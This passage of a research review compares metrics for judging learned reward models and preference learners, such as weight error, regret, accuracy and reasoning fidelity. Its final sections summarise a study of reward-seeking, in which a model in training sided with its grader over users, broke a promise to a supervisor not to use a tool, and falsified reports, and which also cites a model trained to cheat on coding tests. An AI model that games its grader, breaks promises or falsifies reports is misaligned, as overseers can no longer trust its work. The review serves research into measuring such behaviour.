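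The same dependence limits regret as a measure of learning. In the example with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, a developer who trains long enough to benefit from the error, but not hundreds of times longer, would measure more regret after training on the true reward than on the distorted one, even though no reward model can represent people's preferences better than the true reward. Regret after training is the right measure for deciding whether to deploy that policy, but it can misrank reward models on how well they have learned what people want.

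## Experiments in which the true preferences are known

The worst-case proofs show that the metrics can disagree, sometimes badly, but not how often they disagree in ordinary training. Experimenters can measure this in a simulation, where they choose a true reward and show the learner only the choices of a simulated person who has that reward. Because they know the true reward, they can calculate all four metrics for the same learner.

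In small tasks, the true reward is a formula with a few weights. Experimenters working with language models instead treat the scores of a reference reward model as the true reward.

### Different weights, same route

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, simulated people who choose between pairs of robot paths. Each simulated user judges a path by its cost, a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from another car. The robot has to work out the weights from ten answers. Wilde and colleagues scored the result in two ways:

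weight error = ½ × (1 − cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights)

path error = (true cost of the robot's path / true cost of the best path) − 1.

Weight error is a form of parameter error that ignores scale. It is 0 when the two sets of weights point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Path error is regret as a share of the best possible cost. If the best route costs the user 10 and the robot takes one that costs 12, the path error is 0.2.

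They compared two methods of choosing which questions to ask. The entropy method selects the question whose answer should reveal most about the weights. The maximum-regret method selects two paths that could each still be the best, given the answers so far, and for which mistaking one for the other would be the worst error.

In one task, a robot crossed a building in which the user liked or disliked robot traffic in 18 different areas. There were 19 weights to learn, one for each area and one for travel time. The maximum-regret and entropy methods had equally poor weight errors, but their path errors differed greatly. The maximum-regret method found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions, while the entropy method still had an average path error of about 0.15 after eight. A researcher who reported only weight error would have missed this difference.

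The numbers of candidate paths and weights explain the result. Wilde and colleagues had only 5 to 32 candidate paths for each pair of start and goal. Five yes-or-no answers can in principle identify one path among 32, even though ten are too few to determine 19 continuous weights.

A driving task with four features gave the opposite pattern. The entropy method ended with the smaller weight error, but the two methods did about equally well on path error. Wilde and colleagues also drew 3,000 random sets of weights for this task. The weight errors were spread evenly over the whole range, but the path errors clustered at a few values because many different weights make the car drive the same way.

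The comparison somewhat favours the maximum-regret method, which chooses its questions using almost the same quantity that path error measures. Weight error is also defensible as a metric, because a robot can take the right path in one situation by luck, whereas the right weights will serve it in every situation.

Wilde and colleagues tested this reply too. They generated 40 simulated drivers and 200 estimates of each driver's weights, then moved the other car to create five new situations. Path error in the original situation had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the new ones, while weight error had a correlation of only 0.28. In a version with more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. Weight error was a reliable guide only below about 0.01, an angle of less than 11 or 12 degrees between the learned and true weights. Estimates this accurate lost nothing in any of the new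 situations.

In the matrix proposed earlier, this is a high correlation between guiding action in the original setting and guiding action in a new one, though the new setting was only the same road with another car in a different place. When Wilde and colleagues gave the robot in the building a new start and goal, neither metric predicted how well it would do. Its new route crossed areas about which the old answers contained little information.

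The driving task also shows that accuracy depends on which questions are asked. Simulated users picked the path that was truly better for them 84 per cent of the time on the entropy method's questions and 94 per cent of the time on the maximum-regret method's. Even a learner that knew the true weights perfectly would therefore average only these accuracies when predicting the users' choices. Comparing accuracy across different sets of questions means little without these ceilings, which are hard to know outside a simulation.

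### Small average losses and large worst ones

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) simulates people who sometimes have no firm preference, unlike the simulated drivers, who made mistakes but always had one. This happens when strong considerations point both ways or when nothing important is at stake, but the person has to answer anyway. In each decision, a rule has to choose one of five candidates for some benefit, such as a donated kidney. Every candidate has five features, scored from 0 to 1, and each person's true weights on these features add up to 1.

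The learner assumes that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, and it keeps asking questions until its estimate settles. Flanigan and Si repeated this for 40 random sets of true weights and three ways of answering when torn. They measured the total difference between learned and true weights, which can be at most 2, and two kinds of regret. Average regret is the share of the reward at stake that the learned rule loses over random decisions. Worst-case regret is the rule's largest loss on any single decision, as a share of the most that could be at stake in any decision.

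| What the person does when torn | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Goes by the most important feature that settles the matter | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The weight errors were between 14 and 24 per cent of their maximum, which indicates that the learner had misunderstood these people quite seriously, even though its average regret was very low. Coin-tossing did less harm than following the top feature when measured by average regret, but more when measured by worst-case regret. Flanigan and Si explain that when people follow the top feature, the learner puts too much weight on features that do matter, so its mistakes are less extreme.

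A simpler case shows how the worst-case loss can be so much larger than the average. Suppose someone gives equal weight to the years of life a patient would gain and to the patient's dependants, and the learner estimates weights of 0.7 and 0.3. For most pairs of patients, both sets of weights lead to the same choice. But suppose one patient scores 1 on years gained and 0 on dependants, and another scores 0.55 and 1. The learner values them at 0.70 and 0.685 and picks the first. Their true values are 0.50 and 0.775, so the choice loses 0.275. Such pairs are uncommon among random patients, so they hardly affect the average.

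Flanigan and Si prove that a total weight error of e limits regret to 2e. In this setting, the limit can be halved to e. The learner prefers a worse candidate only if its weight errors shift the difference between the two candidates' scores by at least the resulting loss. Two candidates differ by at most 1 on any feature, so a total weight error of e shifts that difference by at most e. In the example, e is 0.4 and the loss is 0.275. In the experiment, weight errors of 14 to 24 per cent correspond to values of e between 0.28 and 0.48, and the worst-case losses were between 0.17 and 0.39 on the same scale. Weight error therefore indicated the worst-case loss fairly well but the average loss poorly.

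The metrics agreed when one learner was much better than another. Flanigan and Si also let simulated people answer that they could not decide, and gave the learner a model of what such an answer implies. In one setting, this learner's weight error after 100 questions was 0.014. The error was 0.16 for a learner with ordinary forced choices, even though the simulated people answered those exactly as the learner assumed, and 0.34 for a learner that discarded the undecided answers. Average regret after 25 questions was 0.03 per cent for the first learner, and 1.2 and 1.8 per cent for the other two. The first learner also had the lowest worst-case regret.

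In another of Flanigan and Si's examples, no metric based on choices would detect the failure. A rule has to award two benefits, one after the other, and each can go to Ann or to Ben. The person who sets the rule mainly wants an equal split, with a weight of 0.9, but also slightly favours Ann, who is family, with a weight of 0.1. When this person is asked who should get the first benefit, the equal choice is whoever will not get the second, which the question leaves open. In Flanigan and Si's model, the two possibilities cancel, so only the preference for family affects the answer. A learner that gives no weight to equality can therefore match the probability of every answer exactly, with the highest possible accuracy and zero divergence. It then gives both benefits to Ann, and its regret is 0.85, close to the worst possible. More questions of the same kind would not reveal the weight on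 equality.

Ghosal and colleagues found a similar mismatch between divergence and regret in simulations where a person moves across a grid of coloured squares and each colour has its own reward. They compared the behaviour of one extremely short-sighted person, who cared about little beyond the next step, with the behaviour that the Boltzmann model predicts under many different rewards. The divergence was close to zero for all of these rewards, so a good fit could not identify the true one. A learner that relied on the Boltzmann model also had more regret than one that accounted for the short-sightedness. For extremely optimistic or pessimistic people, the divergence was about equally high under every reward, so a researcher would at least know that something was wrong.

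### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison with language models. They trained ten reward models on about 112,000 preference pairs from public datasets, starting each from the same language model with 8 billion parameters. Before training each one, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a different share of the pairs. They then used each reward model as the reference and the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 combinations.

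They optimised a policy for every reward model in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling with n = 1,280. The other was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common policy-gradient method, without a KL penalty. They scored the outcome with a "normalised drop ratio":

The metric divides the increase in reference reward from training on the learned reward by the increase from training on the reference reward itself. Both increases are measured from the reference reward at the start of training.

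If the starting policy averages 2, the policy trained on the learned reward averages 5, and the policy trained on the reference averages 6, the ratio is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 3/4. Wen and colleagues call this ratio "policy regret", but it rises as the policy gets better. The closest quantity to regret in the usual sense is 1 minus the ratio, here 1/4. Their positive correlations between accuracy and "regret" therefore mean that higher accuracy tended to go with better policies. The ratio can also exceed 1, since training on the reference with a particular method may not produce the best possible policy.

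Accuracy had a Spearman correlation (a correlation between ranks) of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with the outcome of PPO. Kendall's τ, another rank statistic in the paper, is easier to interpret. Ignoring ties, its values of 0.66 and 0.47 imply that the more accurate of two reward models had the better outcome about 83 per cent of the time with best-of-n sampling and 73 per cent with PPO, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

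These figures are less certain than two decimal places suggest. In a further experiment on KL penalties with the same reward models, Wen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.48 instead of 0.61 for PPO without a penalty, and do not explain the difference. A moderate penalty raised the correlation to 0.67, but the most accurate reward model then became less likely to produce the best policy. The benefit of a penalty therefore depends on whether someone wants to rank all the reward models or find the best one.

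Wen and colleagues also varied the test prompts on which they measured accuracy. The choice of prompts clearly mattered under best-of-n sampling, where accuracy on coding prompts correlated 0.72 with results on coding prompts but only 0.24 with results on mathematics. Accuracy on mathematics correlated 0.61 with results on mathematics. Matching the category did not always help, since accuracy on difficult chat prompts predicted results on ordinary chat prompts better than accuracy on the ordinary prompts did. This pattern did not hold under PPO, where accuracy on mathematics correlated only 0.15 with results on mathematics. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO, which trains a single policy on all of them. Replacing more of the test prompts with paraphrases steadily weakened the correlation under PPO but had less effect under best-of-n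 sampling.

Taking a test's answers from the language model that will later be optimised helped for PPO but not for best-of-n sampling. For PPO, the correlation was 0.65 with the model's own answers and between 0.53 and 0.60 with answers from three other models. For best-of-n sampling, the model's own answers gave the lowest correlation of the four. The quality of the answers mattered more than their source. The most informative pairs for best-of-n sampling set a middling answer against a poor one, while those for PPO set an excellent answer against a middling one. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO pushing the policy further up the quality scale, where mistakes about excellent answers start to matter.

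They then sampled five answers per prompt instead of two and tried several other measures of the reward model.

| Measure of the reward model | Correlation with best-of-n outcome | Correlation with PPO outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two answers per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, five answers per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reference reward of its pick from five answers | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

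The extra answers helped only slightly. Wen and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt generally worked better than more prompts. But ranking five answers takes more comparisons than ranking two, and with a fixed budget of noisy comparisons, the benefit shrank quickly for best-of-n sampling and was insignificant for PPO. Larger tests did not solve the problem either, because the correlation levelled off as the test grew. Measurement noise cannot account for the whole gap between accuracy and outcome, so the accuracy score must leave out some of what determines the outcome.

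The third row of the table is a small regret test, since it records the reference reward gained by letting the reward model choose among five answers. It predicted the result of choosing among 1,280 answers no better than plain accuracy on the same answers did. Measuring regret under light optimisation evidently can't replace measuring it under heavy optimisation.

Calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual win rates, was nearly useless as a predictor. A reward model that gave each answer in every pair a 50% chance of winning, and was right half the time, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between answers. Learner X picks the best answer despite being badly calibrated. The experiment's design may also have contributed, because the reference always prefers the same answer in a given pair. A reward model that is appropriately uncertain about pairs on which people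 would disagree therefore looks badly calibrated when compared with it.

### Thirteen reward models from different sources

Shang and colleagues used existing reward models instead of making a family of their own. They chose 13 with a wide range of scores on a public benchmark. On each one, they trained four language models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters, three times each, using a policy-gradient method called RLOO. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the reference.

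Their aim was to test a version of accuracy that follows from their theory of reward errors. Harm-aware accuracy counts a comparison as correct if

highest score of a rejected answer < the larger of (score of the preferred answer, average score of the policy's own answers).

Suppose the reward model gives the policy's own answers an average score of 0.5, the preferred answer 0.1, and the rejected answer 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because both answers score below the policy's average and training will generally make both rarer. If the rejected answer scored 0.7, training would encourage it, and both measures would count this as a mistake.

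By definition, harm-aware accuracy is never lower than ordinary accuracy on the same comparisons. It could also become too lenient. If the test answers came from a much weaker language model than the one being trained, nearly all of them might score below the policy's average, and then almost any reward model would look nearly perfect. Because the average depends on the policy, a benchmark could not publish a single harm-aware score for each reward model. Shang and colleagues regard this dependence as desirable, since the best reward model differs from policy to policy. The metric requires little extra computation compared with training.

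They judged each version of accuracy by its rank correlation with the rise in reference reward, and also by what they call regret, which here means the loss from picking the reward model with the highest accuracy:

100 × (gain from the best reward model − gain from the one picked) / gain from the best reward model.

If the best of the 13 raises the reference reward by 0.10 and the most accurate one raises it by 0.08, the regret is 20.

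Harm-aware accuracy usually had the higher correlation with the gain, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less. But every correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative; in those cases, more accurate reward models tended to train worse policies. Shang and colleagues found no consistent improvement from giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the policy was likely to write. They saw the same general pattern with a different set of prompts, a different reference and a GPT model as the judge. Accuracy predicted the results markedly worse when they measured it on the public benchmark instead of on prompts from the training set.

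They see two obstacles to doing better. Rankings contain only coarse information about the true reward, and benchmarks often lack the prompts and answers that matter in training. Wen and colleagues' results are consistent with both, since the correlations they measured stopped improving as the test grew and depended on the kind of prompt.

### Why one correlation is 0.75 and the other below 0.4

Part of the difference could be chance. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8, which includes 0.75. Shang and colleagues found low correlations with four language models, but they used the same 13 reward models each time, so the four results are not independent. Wen and colleagues' 90 combinations also come from only ten reward models.

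The difference in optimisation methods also explains some of the gap. The 0.75 figure is for best-of-n sampling, whereas Shang and colleagues used only policy gradients. The closest comparison is with Wen and colleagues' PPO results of 0.61 and 0.48, where the gap is much smaller.

The source of the errors is the most interesting possible explanation. Wen and colleagues flipped labels so that a dataset with 10 per cent flipped and one with 25 per cent flipped disagree on exactly 15 per cent of their labels. Their ten reward models therefore lie roughly along a line from clean to noisy. The further apart two models are, the less they should agree on test pairs, and the worse one should substitute for the other. Accuracy and outcome both depend on this difference in noise, so they should be highly correlated.

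Reward models from different developers differ in more than accuracy. One might overrate long answers and another confident ones, so two equally accurate models could push a policy in different directions. They may also differ in how widely they spread their scores over the policy's answers, which affects how fast the policy learns. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the learned rewards and the reference shared a base model and most of their training data, so any quirk from these sources would have counted as part of the true preferences.

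How well a metric predicts outcomes also depends on how much the reward models differ in quality. Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on a tenth of the data, another on two tenths, and so on. Accuracy predicted the outcome of best-of-n sampling much less well for these models than for reward models that were trained on the same data but started from language models of different sizes, between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They think this is probably because the reward models trained on different amounts of data were very similar to one another, an effect Campbell and Fiske warned of. Such similarity is a less natural explanation for Shang and colleagues' results, because they chose reward models with a wide range of benchmark scores, though those models may still have differed little in how well they agreed with ArmoRM.

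An experiment that used the same reference and training method for both kinds of reward model would separate these explanations. Until then, the lower figures are the safer guide for a developer choosing among reward models from different sources, because that choice resembles Shang and colleagues' experiment. Wen and colleagues' figures suit a developer who wants to know how cleaner labels would affect a single recipe.

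### Accuracy while the policy moves

Both studies measured accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) tracked how accuracy changes during training in a two-dimensional task. An action is a point on a square, and the true reward is a bumpy surface over that square. The policy starts as a cloud of points around the centre. The reward model is a network too small to match the whole surface, and it learns from comparisons between points in the starting cloud.

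At regular intervals during training, Ackermann and colleagues drew pairs of points from the current policy and checked whether the reward model ranked them in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy started high and fell quickly as the policy changed. The true reward rose for a while and then declined. An accuracy score from before training would have been misleading for every policy after the starting one.

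Their remedy needs no new comparisons. They retrain the reward model on the old ones, but give each comparison the weight

(current probability of the first answer × current probability of the second) / (the same product under the starting policy).

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting one to produce one answer and twice as likely to produce the other, that comparison gets a weight of six. A simple network cannot fit the surface everywhere, and the weights make it fit best around the answers the current policy is likely to produce. In the toy task, three rounds of this brought the policy close to the best possible, while ordinary training got stuck.

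The method also helped language models. On a summarisation task with a model of 1 billion parameters, a reference reward model scored the policy's summaries above the dataset's own in 63 per cent of cases after ordinary PPO, and in 74 per cent after three rounds of the new method. But this is weaker evidence that falling accuracy was the problem, for two reasons. The raw weights vary so much for long texts that Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, so a comparison that should count a million times as much as another counts only about 1.4 per cent more. The method also changes the KL penalty, which in each round holds the policy near its latest version instead of the original. In a single-run comparison, the win rate was 59.6 per cent for PPO, 67.5 per cent for PPO with only the new penalty, and 68.6 per cent for the full method after two rounds and 71.7 per cent after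 three. Most of the gain seems to have come from letting the policy move further, and a smaller part from correcting the reward model.

### A reference model in place of people

A reference reward model gives an answer the same score every time, and its preferences are never circular. People are less consistent. Flanigan and Si reviewed interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices between kidney patients, and found signs of indecision in 18 of them. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The simulated users in the driving task were unrealistic in a different way. Their weights were drawn at random by Wilde and colleagues, so some users wanted a car that did not follow the road.

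A reference can also have the same errors as the reward models it is used to evaluate. If both overrate long answers, measured regret will be zero even for a policy that learns to ramble. Shang and colleagues guard against the quirks of a single model by using a second reference and a GPT judge. Ackermann and colleagues do so with an experiment in which a GPT model both labels the training data and judges the results. None of these checks can detect an error that all the models share.

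In these experiments, accuracy means agreement with true preferences that contain no noise. If accuracy still fails to predict the outcome, careless or inconsistent voters can't be the reason. A successful prediction applies to people only if their preferences resemble the ones used in the experiment.

Ghosal and colleagues compromised by assigning real people a known reward to pursue, so the mistakes were human but the preferences were not the participants' own. They gave seven participants a list of what each colour in a grid was worth and asked them to choose between routes and to steer through the grid, with controls that sometimes slipped. Each participant did both tasks with five different lists. The researchers used four lists to estimate how consistently the person acted and the fifth to test what a learner could infer. In steering, which people found difficult, learners that used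 this estimate had lower regret than learners that assumed the standard value of β = 1. In choosing between routes, which people did almost perfectly, the estimate made little difference.

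## Experiments that separate a preference from what goes with it

People often prefer the longer of two answers because it is more thorough. A reward model that only counts words can therefore predict many of their choices without measuring thoroughness. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) names length and flattery as two features that reward models pick up in this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known parallel in medical imaging, where a pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of detecting signs of disease.

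### Why held-out data can miss the problem

Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 80 per cent of comparisons. A reward model that just counts words scores 80 per cent on held-out comparisons from the same source, however many there are. Another reward model that judges thoroughness, with some random mistakes, might also score 80 per cent. But when the better answer is shorter, the word counter is always wrong, while the other model is still right about 80 per cent of the time. A test on such comparisons therefore provides discriminant evidence.

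*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) deliberately creates the correlation in the training data and removes it from the test data. A flattering opening phrase appears on 80 per cent of the preferred answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones in the training data, but on 30 per cent of both in the test data. A reward model that responded only to the phrase would score 80 per cent on held-out pairs made like the training data, counting ties as half correct, but 50 per cent on the test data.

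Public benchmarks can contain such correlations by accident. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a method for finding shortcuts in text data and applies it to RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark for reward models. In one of the benchmark's six parts, nine of the ten strongest cues to the right answer did not depend on particular words, and length and formatting dominated. In another part, which tests precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate cues was significant. That part may be free of shortcuts, or it may contain shortcuts that the method could not represent.

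A tester can also rewrite an answer and check whether the ranking changes. *DynaCF* (2026) keeps the content of the preferred answer but neutralises features such as formatting, wordiness or tone. If a reward model scores the preferred answer 2.0 and the rejected one 1.5, and the preferred answer drops to 1.3 without its bullet points, then the ranking depended on the bullet points. The method assigns zero sensitivity to any pair without a valid rewrite, so a low average sensitivity could partly reflect a lack of rewrites.

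It is hard to rewrite an answer so that only one attribute changes. Correcting its facts, for example, may also make it longer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) notes this problem and addresses it by pairing two answers with an unrelated question and labelling them a tie. Neither answers the question, so a reward model that still prefers one of them, such as the one with bullet points, is responding to something irrelevant.

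### Values tied to surface features

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to values. It distinguishes deep values, which people endorse on reflection, from shallow preferences, which people happen to have. The test presents a series of choices that either a deep value or a shallow preference could fully explain, then a choice for which the two predict different answers.

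In one example, a user choosing between AI legal assistants always picks one that avoids harm and gives frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and gives few updates. From these choices, a language model predicts whether the user will next pick an assistant that avoids harm but gives few updates or one that corrects errors and gives frequent updates. The "deep value generalisation rate" is the share of predictions that follow the value (avoiding harm) rather than the surface feature (frequent updates).

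The benchmark uses eleven values. Six are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as fidelity and justice, and five are social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and security. GPT-4o generated candidate surface features, and Ashkinaze and colleagues kept 20 after asking people how shallow, neutral and widely applicable they were. They then combined values and features in eight settings, including healthcare and finance.

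People took part in three checks:

1. Twenty-eight participants rated pairs of values and pairs of surface features on a scale from −2 (deep) to +2 (shallow). Values averaged −0.98 and surface features 0.34, a difference of about one standard deviation. Leaving out neutral ratings, 70 per cent fell on the expected side. For the 20 features in the benchmark, the figure was 91 per cent, but this is partly a result of selection, because the researchers had used the same ratings to choose those features.
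2. Participants learned which value a user preferred and predicted the user's choice. They picked the option with that value in 91 per cent of 200 trials.
3. Participants learned which combinations of value and feature the two options represented and had to match them up. They were right in 98 per cent of 210 trials.

Nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Meta then took the main test, giving 104,725 usable answers. On average they followed the value only 30 per cent of the time, with rates ranging from 23 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini to 40 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The rate also varied by value, and was 51 per cent for tradition and 42 per cent for universalism.

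The 30 per cent rate is less clearly a failure. The earlier choices fit both explanations equally well, so they give no reason to favour either. A careful observer who thought beforehand that update frequency was the more likely explanation should still think so after 40 choices. This may be why more examples did not help. The rate was 31 per cent for the shortest lists and 30 per cent for the longest. People might also follow the surface feature, but none of the three checks asked them to predict a choice in which the value and the feature conflicted. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-aligned choice is not always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rates.

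In follow-up experiments, telling models to go by the user's underlying values instead of shallow preferences raised the average only to 33 per cent. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent, and their explanations often mentioned the surface features. But the models scored 95 and 99 per cent when given the second and third human checks, which state the values explicitly. They could apply a value once they knew what it was, so their difficulty seems to be working out which value explained the earlier choices.

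The models also made similar predictions. Pairs of models agreed on 74 per cent of questions on average, whereas independent predictions at these rates would agree on about 58 per cent. A second language model would therefore be a weak check on the first. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write an assessment before giving a verdict, which lets an evaluator check the reasons too. In an example from *R-Align*, a user says a presentation went terribly. One answer offers sympathy and a short list of suggestions, and the other is clinical. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but the reason it gives is that the bullet points are easier to scan.

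The paper calls this spurious correctness, and measures it as the share of correct verdicts whose reasons miss the decisive difference between the answers. Its "fidelity score" counts only the cases where verdict and reasons are both right:

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons).

The reference reasons come from Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model. For one benchmark, HelpSteer3, it combined comments from human reviewers. For the other two, it wrote a justification based only on which answer was supposed to win. Gemini 3 Pro also judged whether each reward model's reasons matched the reference. On 53 examples that people also judged, its agreement with them had an F1 score of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1.

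The fidelity score may explain why the two reward models described earlier had opposite effects on a policy despite their similar accuracy. Qwen3-14B, the successful model, was right 74.1 per cent of the time on HelpSteer3 and RRM-32B 74.7 per cent, but their fidelity scores were 44.5 and 30.6 per cent respectively.

Across the reward models in the study, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at only 0.366 with the trained policy's average performance, compared with 0.947 for fidelity. The other two benchmarks showed a similar gap. But these correlations come from only seven reward models, and one of them, RRM-32B, has a large effect. Without it, the published scores give correlations on HelpSteer3 of about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, so fidelity is still the better predictor, but accuracy no longer looks like a poor one.

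The training experiments are more persuasive because they change the reasons while keeping the starting model and training settings the same. One version of each reward model was rewarded for every correct verdict, and the other was rewarded only when its reasons were also correct.

| Reward model | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Fidelity on HelpSteer3 | Average score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
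| 8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

The two 8B models (8 billion parameters each) had almost the same accuracy, but the policy trained with the second scored 2.1 points higher. Training on verdicts alone also made the 14B model's reasons worse. Its accuracy rose from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons rose from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar decline, which was reversed by rewarding reasons as well as verdicts.

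Better reasons may not fully explain the better policies. The second version of each reward model also learned from the judgements of two other language models, one that wrote the reference reasons and one that checked the matches during training. It may have learned useful information from them that had little to do with avoiding shortcuts. The fidelity score also depends on which model wrote the reference reasons. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of wrong reasons in the study, 5.6 per cent on HelpSteer3, but its reasons were compared with references it had written itself.

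A more basic objection is that the reasons a model writes may not be the ones that determine its verdict. A reward model could learn to cite empathy in its explanations while still choosing the answer with bullet points, and its fidelity score would be high. Rewarding the right explanations might encourage this. Tests that rewrite answers, like those in *DynaCF*, could detect the problem, since removing the bullet points would change the verdict but removing the empathy would not.

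### What a reward model represents and what it uses

Most reward models output only a number, the reward, so there are no written reasons to check. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) instead studies what these models compute before they output the reward. A reward model first turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Its last layer then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give the reward.

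Wang and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and train a simple classifier, or probe, to predict one quality of an answer from the model's representation. Their benchmark, MRMBench, has six probes, for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness probe classifies answers as harmful or harmless in the easy version, and must also detect minor harm in the hard version.

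No reward model ranked high on all six qualities. On the easy version of the test, UltraRM-13B scored 90.9 per cent for coherence but only 54.5 per cent for harmlessness, while GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 69.9 per cent for coherence and 90.9 per cent for harmlessness. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

A successful probe shows that a representation contains some information, but not that the reward depends on it. Suppose a representation has one number for length and another for harmlessness, and the last layer gives harmlessness a weight of zero. The probe would detect harmlessness perfectly even though harmlessness had no effect on the reward. Similarly, a high score on the verbosity probe does not show whether wordiness raises or lowers the reward, because the reward model has to detect wordiness in either case.

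Wang and colleagues also trained ten reward models, using two base models and five amounts of preference data, and used each to train the same language model. For every quality, the probe's accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often the trained language model beat its starting version on that quality. This is good convergent evidence but provides little discriminant evidence, because more data could have improved all six probes and all six outcomes together. To pass Campbell and Fiske's checks, the harmlessness probe would have to predict harmlessness better than the helpfulness probe does.

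In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used the representations to decide when to trust the reward. During training, they discarded answers whose representations were far from every cluster of examples for the six qualities. The resulting language model beat its starting version 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 57 per cent for ordinary training and 54 per cent when they discarded the same number of answers at random. The representations therefore help identify unreliable rewards, although distance from a cluster does not directly measure what a reward depends on.

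### When the grader and the users disagree

A trained policy can also learn the wrong thing, even from an accurate reward. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores the policy's outputs. If the grader always rewards what users want, a policy that aims for a high score will behave the same as one that aims to serve users, and no test with the same grader will distinguish them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes an experiment that distinguishes them.

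The researchers trained copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that present as fact a conflict between what the grader wants and what users want. The documents describe what each party wants, but never how an AI system responds. Simply telling a model about the conflict may not work, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test.

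An early version used documents about only one party, and it failed. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and starts using it, the model may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like that style too. The final version therefore gives the grader and another party opposite preferences, then reverses them in a second copy of the model:

grader gap = (rate of style f when the grader wants f and users want the opposite) − (rate of f when the grader wants the opposite and users want f).

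If a model uses double quotation marks 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 20 per cent in the second, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. The researchers used three harmless choices of coding style, and also tested cases where the grader conflicted with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.

They applied the method to four stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader at later stages, whichever party was on the other side. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to the documents. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and smaller and less certain in the other two.

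Another experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish the task.

| What the documents say | Early stage breaks its promise | Late stage breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

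The late model looks more honest than the other model in the second row, but much less honest in the first. An evaluator who tested it only while it believed the grader rewarded honesty would have got a very misleading result. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they had set, as a simulation checks a metric against a known reward. They trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three tests, however, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers note that the original model already favoured the grader and that training to please users had worked least well, so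 this result may have been correct. The gap did move towards users compared with the original model. They also tested a model that another organisation had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average grader gap on one style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 before that training.

The method is therefore better supported for measuring changes in a model than for determining which party it favours overall. A gap near zero is also hard to interpret, because the model may have no preference for the grader or may not have learned from the documents. The evidence that the model sides with the grader more as training proceeds comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks.

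### How much a hidden correlate matters

These experiments measure what happens when a preference and its correlate conflict, but not how often such conflicts arise in use. In the *Deep Value Benchmark*, models followed the surface feature in 70 per cent of conflicts on average. An assistant that did the same would get 1.4 per cent of a user's decisions wrong for this reason if conflicts arose in 2 per cent of them, and 35 per cent wrong if conflicts arose in half.

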